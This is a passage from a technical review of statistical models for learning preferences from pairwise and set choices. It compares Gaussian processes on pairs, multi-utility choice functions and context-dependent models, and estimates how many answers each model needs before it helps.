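With fewer than 800 human votes, fitting a model to the votes alone sometimes failed, because an option that wins or loses every comparison gets an infinite estimate. DIAL's rankings agreed well with held-out votes even with these smaller numbers of votes. With 800 or more votes, its advantage was modest, at most about 0.07 in rank correlation, which has a maximum of 1.

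The shared scores didn't suit every kind of prompt. In every usable split of the data for non-English prompts, a statistical test using all the available votes rejected the assumption that human utilities follow these scores. The test no longer rejected the assumption in any split when the researchers refitted the scores to those prompts alone.

DIAL has no history term, and it assumes that people have no position bias. It also takes the human comparisons as given. Cai and colleagues leave to future work how to choose which comparisons to collect, which an adaptive search would need to know.

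### A Gaussian process on pairs

*Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, González and Sejdinovic, 2020) drops the assumption that each option has a utility. It models the logit of the probability that x beats y directly as a function g(x, y), with g(y, x) = −g(x, y). Since g doesn't have to be a difference between two utilities, the model allows cycles in which x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x.

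The two kinds of model differ in how far an answer about one pair carries over to another. Let k(a, b) be the similarity of two options, from 0 for unrelated options to 1 for identical ones. The covariance between g(a, b) and g(c, d) is

- k(a, c) + k(b, d) − k(a, d) − k(b, c) with a single utility, and
- k(a, c) × k(b, d) − k(a, d) × k(b, c) with the model on pairs.

Suppose x, y and z are unrelated. With a single utility, g(x, y) and g(x, z) have a correlation of 0.5, so learning that x beats y makes it more likely that x beats z. In the model on pairs, the correlation is zero, so an answer about x and y helps only with pairs whose members resemble x and y. The answers identify g for the pairs that the program has shown, and the estimates for other pairs depend on the choice of k. Chau and colleagues prove that, with a suitable k, the model can approximate any bounded, continuous g that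 reverses sign when the options swap and fades to zero for extreme options.

This flexibility doesn't extend to context, because g depends only on the two options being compared. If a buyer always compares x with y after seeing expensive memory, and y with z after seeing cheap memory, the model may treat the resulting cycle as a fixed part of the buyer's preferences. Its predictions will then be wrong when the earlier queries change.

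The researchers compared the two Gaussian processes on real contests and citations, not on people's choices between options. The table shows each model's accuracy on held-out results.

| Data | Gaussian process on pairs | Gaussian process with one utility | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fights between chameleons | 78% | 51% | 71% |
| Fights between flat lizards | 83% | 80% | 77% |
| American football games | 59% | 51% | 65% |
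| Citations between computer science papers | 74% | 66% | 62% |

Chau and colleagues take the results as evidence that inconsistent preferences are common. But the logistic regression was trained on every contest in both orders, which pushes it towards equal and opposite weights for the two contestants. That makes it a single-utility model too, with utility linear in the features. It came within seven points of the model defined on pairs on the chameleon data and beat it on the football data, so cycles can't explain most of the other single-utility model's failure there. The citation data are better evidence for the more flexible model.

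Without a single utility, "best" has several meanings. It could mean the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other more than half the time, but there may be none if preferences form a cycle. Chau and colleagues cite a study of search-engine rankings in which it was missing far more often than not. "Best" could also mean the option with the highest average win rate, which always exists, apart from ties, but may not be the Condorcet winner. If x beats y 60% of the time, x beats z 55% of the time and y beats z 90% of the time, then x is the Condorcet winner, but y has the highest average, 65% against 57.5% for x. Adding another option that resembles z would widen y's lead.

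### Several utilities at once

Chawla and colleagues' mixture of orderings uses one ordering for each answer. In *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023) let several utilities act together. The buyer may keep more than one option, and she rejects an option only if another beats it on every utility. With the noise scaled to 1,

P(she keeps only x) = Φ(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) × Φ(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) × …,

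where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The probability that she keeps only y has the signs reversed, and otherwise she keeps both. If one utility is for memory and the other for price, x leads y by 1.6 on the first and trails by 1.2 on the second. She keeps only x 11% of the time, only y 5% of the time, and both 84% of the time.

The answers must show when the respondent would keep both options, which a forced choice conceals. The utilities are interchangeable, so the data can't determine their order. Benavoli and colleagues choose the number of utilities by cross-validation, comparing how well models with different numbers of utilities predict answers left out of the fit. In their simulations, the method outperformed earlier ones, including a neural network built on the same idea.

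The "best option" becomes a set containing every option that no other option beats on all the utilities. Computers x, y and z belong to it, and the decoy w does not. Background contrast changes how much weight the buyer gives to memory and price, but not which computer has more memory or which is cheaper, so it does not change the true set. However, the set is only a shortlist, and choosing one computer from it requires a trade-off between memory and price, which the model does not estimate.

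### Context terms for the options on display

Other models keep a utility for each option but let it depend on the set S on display. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, write the utility of option j as

u(j | S) = v(j) + Σ v(j; k) + Σ v(j; k, l) + …

The first term is option j's own utility, the second adds an effect v(j; k) for each other option k on display, and the third adds an effect for each pair of other options. If k is a decoy that helps j, v(j; k) is positive. Choice probabilities are proportional to e^u, where u is the sum of the terms. A neural network estimates the terms, and its depth limits how many options can interact.

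Only differences between utilities affect choices, so the data can't identify the individual terms, but they do identify how much a third option changes the logit between two others. In a test with 22,000 simulated choices among soft drinks, Coke and 7-Up were equally popular when only those two were offered. Adding Pepsi cut Coke's share to 1% and left 7-Up with 50%, a shift of 3.9 logits against Coke. DeepHalo recovered the direction of this effect. However, a population with stable tastes could produce every share in the example if half preferred colas to other soft drinks and nearly everyone preferred Pepsi to Coke. A context term in this model therefore doesn't prove that anyone's utility changed.

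The same caution applies to the real data. For trips to work around San Francisco, the typical probability assigned to the traveller's actual choice rose from 39% with fixed utilities to 45% with DeepHalo. Those data pool many travellers, so differences in taste may account for much of the gain. For shopping trips, allowing more than two other options to interact hardly improved the fit.

Earlier models are simpler. *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) adds the average effect of the other displayed options to each option's own score. *Pacos* (Li and Zhao, 2023) is closer to the general equation. Its attribute weights depend on the options shown, and it has separate terms for comparisons between options and for display position. In the paper's survey of 647 people choosing among online sellers, one seller beat another 45% to 40% in one market but lost 25%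 to 53% when the competing offers changed. Because the better seller can depend on the competing offers, a program using such a model has to recommend the best option for the set from which the buyer will finally choose.

Seshadri and colleagues' proof implies that pairwise answers can't separate these context terms. A program could instead treat earlier options as the context. But 20 computers form 190 pairs, and any of the other 18 computers could have appeared before each pair, so a separate effect for each combination would require 3,420 coefficients.

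### How much data a flexible model needs

An adaptive session may supply 20 to 60 answers. DeepHalo's smallest real data set had 1,845 training choices, and its largest contained over 275,000 hotel searches. A result in *DIAL* makes the problem precise. Leaving out a set of parameters improves predictions, on average, until the number of answers reaches about

(number of parameters left out) / (2 × misfit),

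where the misfit is the average log-likelihood per answer that the simpler model loses even with unlimited data. The result concerns human and model utilities, but it rests on standard likelihood theory, so the same calculation gives a rough guide for other models. The table assumes evenly matched options.

| Addition to a single utility | Extra parameters | Answers needed before it helps |
|---|---|---|
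| Position term, if the first option wins 60% of the time | 1 | 25 |
| History term, if history moves the rate between 45% and 55% | 1 | 100 |
| Separate rate for each pair of 5 options, if a single utility is wrong by 10 points | 6 | 150 |
| Separate rate for each pair of 20 options, with the same error | 171 | 4,200 |

A Gaussian process on pairs needs fewer answers than the last two rows suggest, because it shares information between similar pairs. But in Chau and colleagues' simulations, the single-utility model did better when there were few comparisons and a single utility had generated them.

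A model with a single utility function can learn a preference from a few dozen answers. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) simulates a person who prefers some room temperatures to others. After 19 answers about temperatures from 10 to 25 degrees, the model's estimate left it unclear whether she preferred 20 degrees to 18. After 40, the model gave a probability close to 1 that she did, although neither set of answers included that pair.

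For one person's session, then, a single utility with a position term is usually the better choice, unless the probes show a very large history effect. The program can still allow for a smaller effect by estimating δ from many earlier users and treating it as known, which adds no queries to the current buyer's session. This would correct her answers only to the extent that she resembles the average user.

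A single-utility model can also allow for disturbances that affect every answer about an option. In another of the tutorial's simulations, each temperature had one such random disturbance, as a draught in the house might cause. A model that treated 80 of these answers as independent fitted the noise as if it were preference and understated the uncertainty. Adding a disturbance for each temperature to the model avoided this, with only one extra parameter for its typical size. A lasting carry-over effect, in which choosing a computer makes it more attractive for the rest of the session, could cause similar errors.
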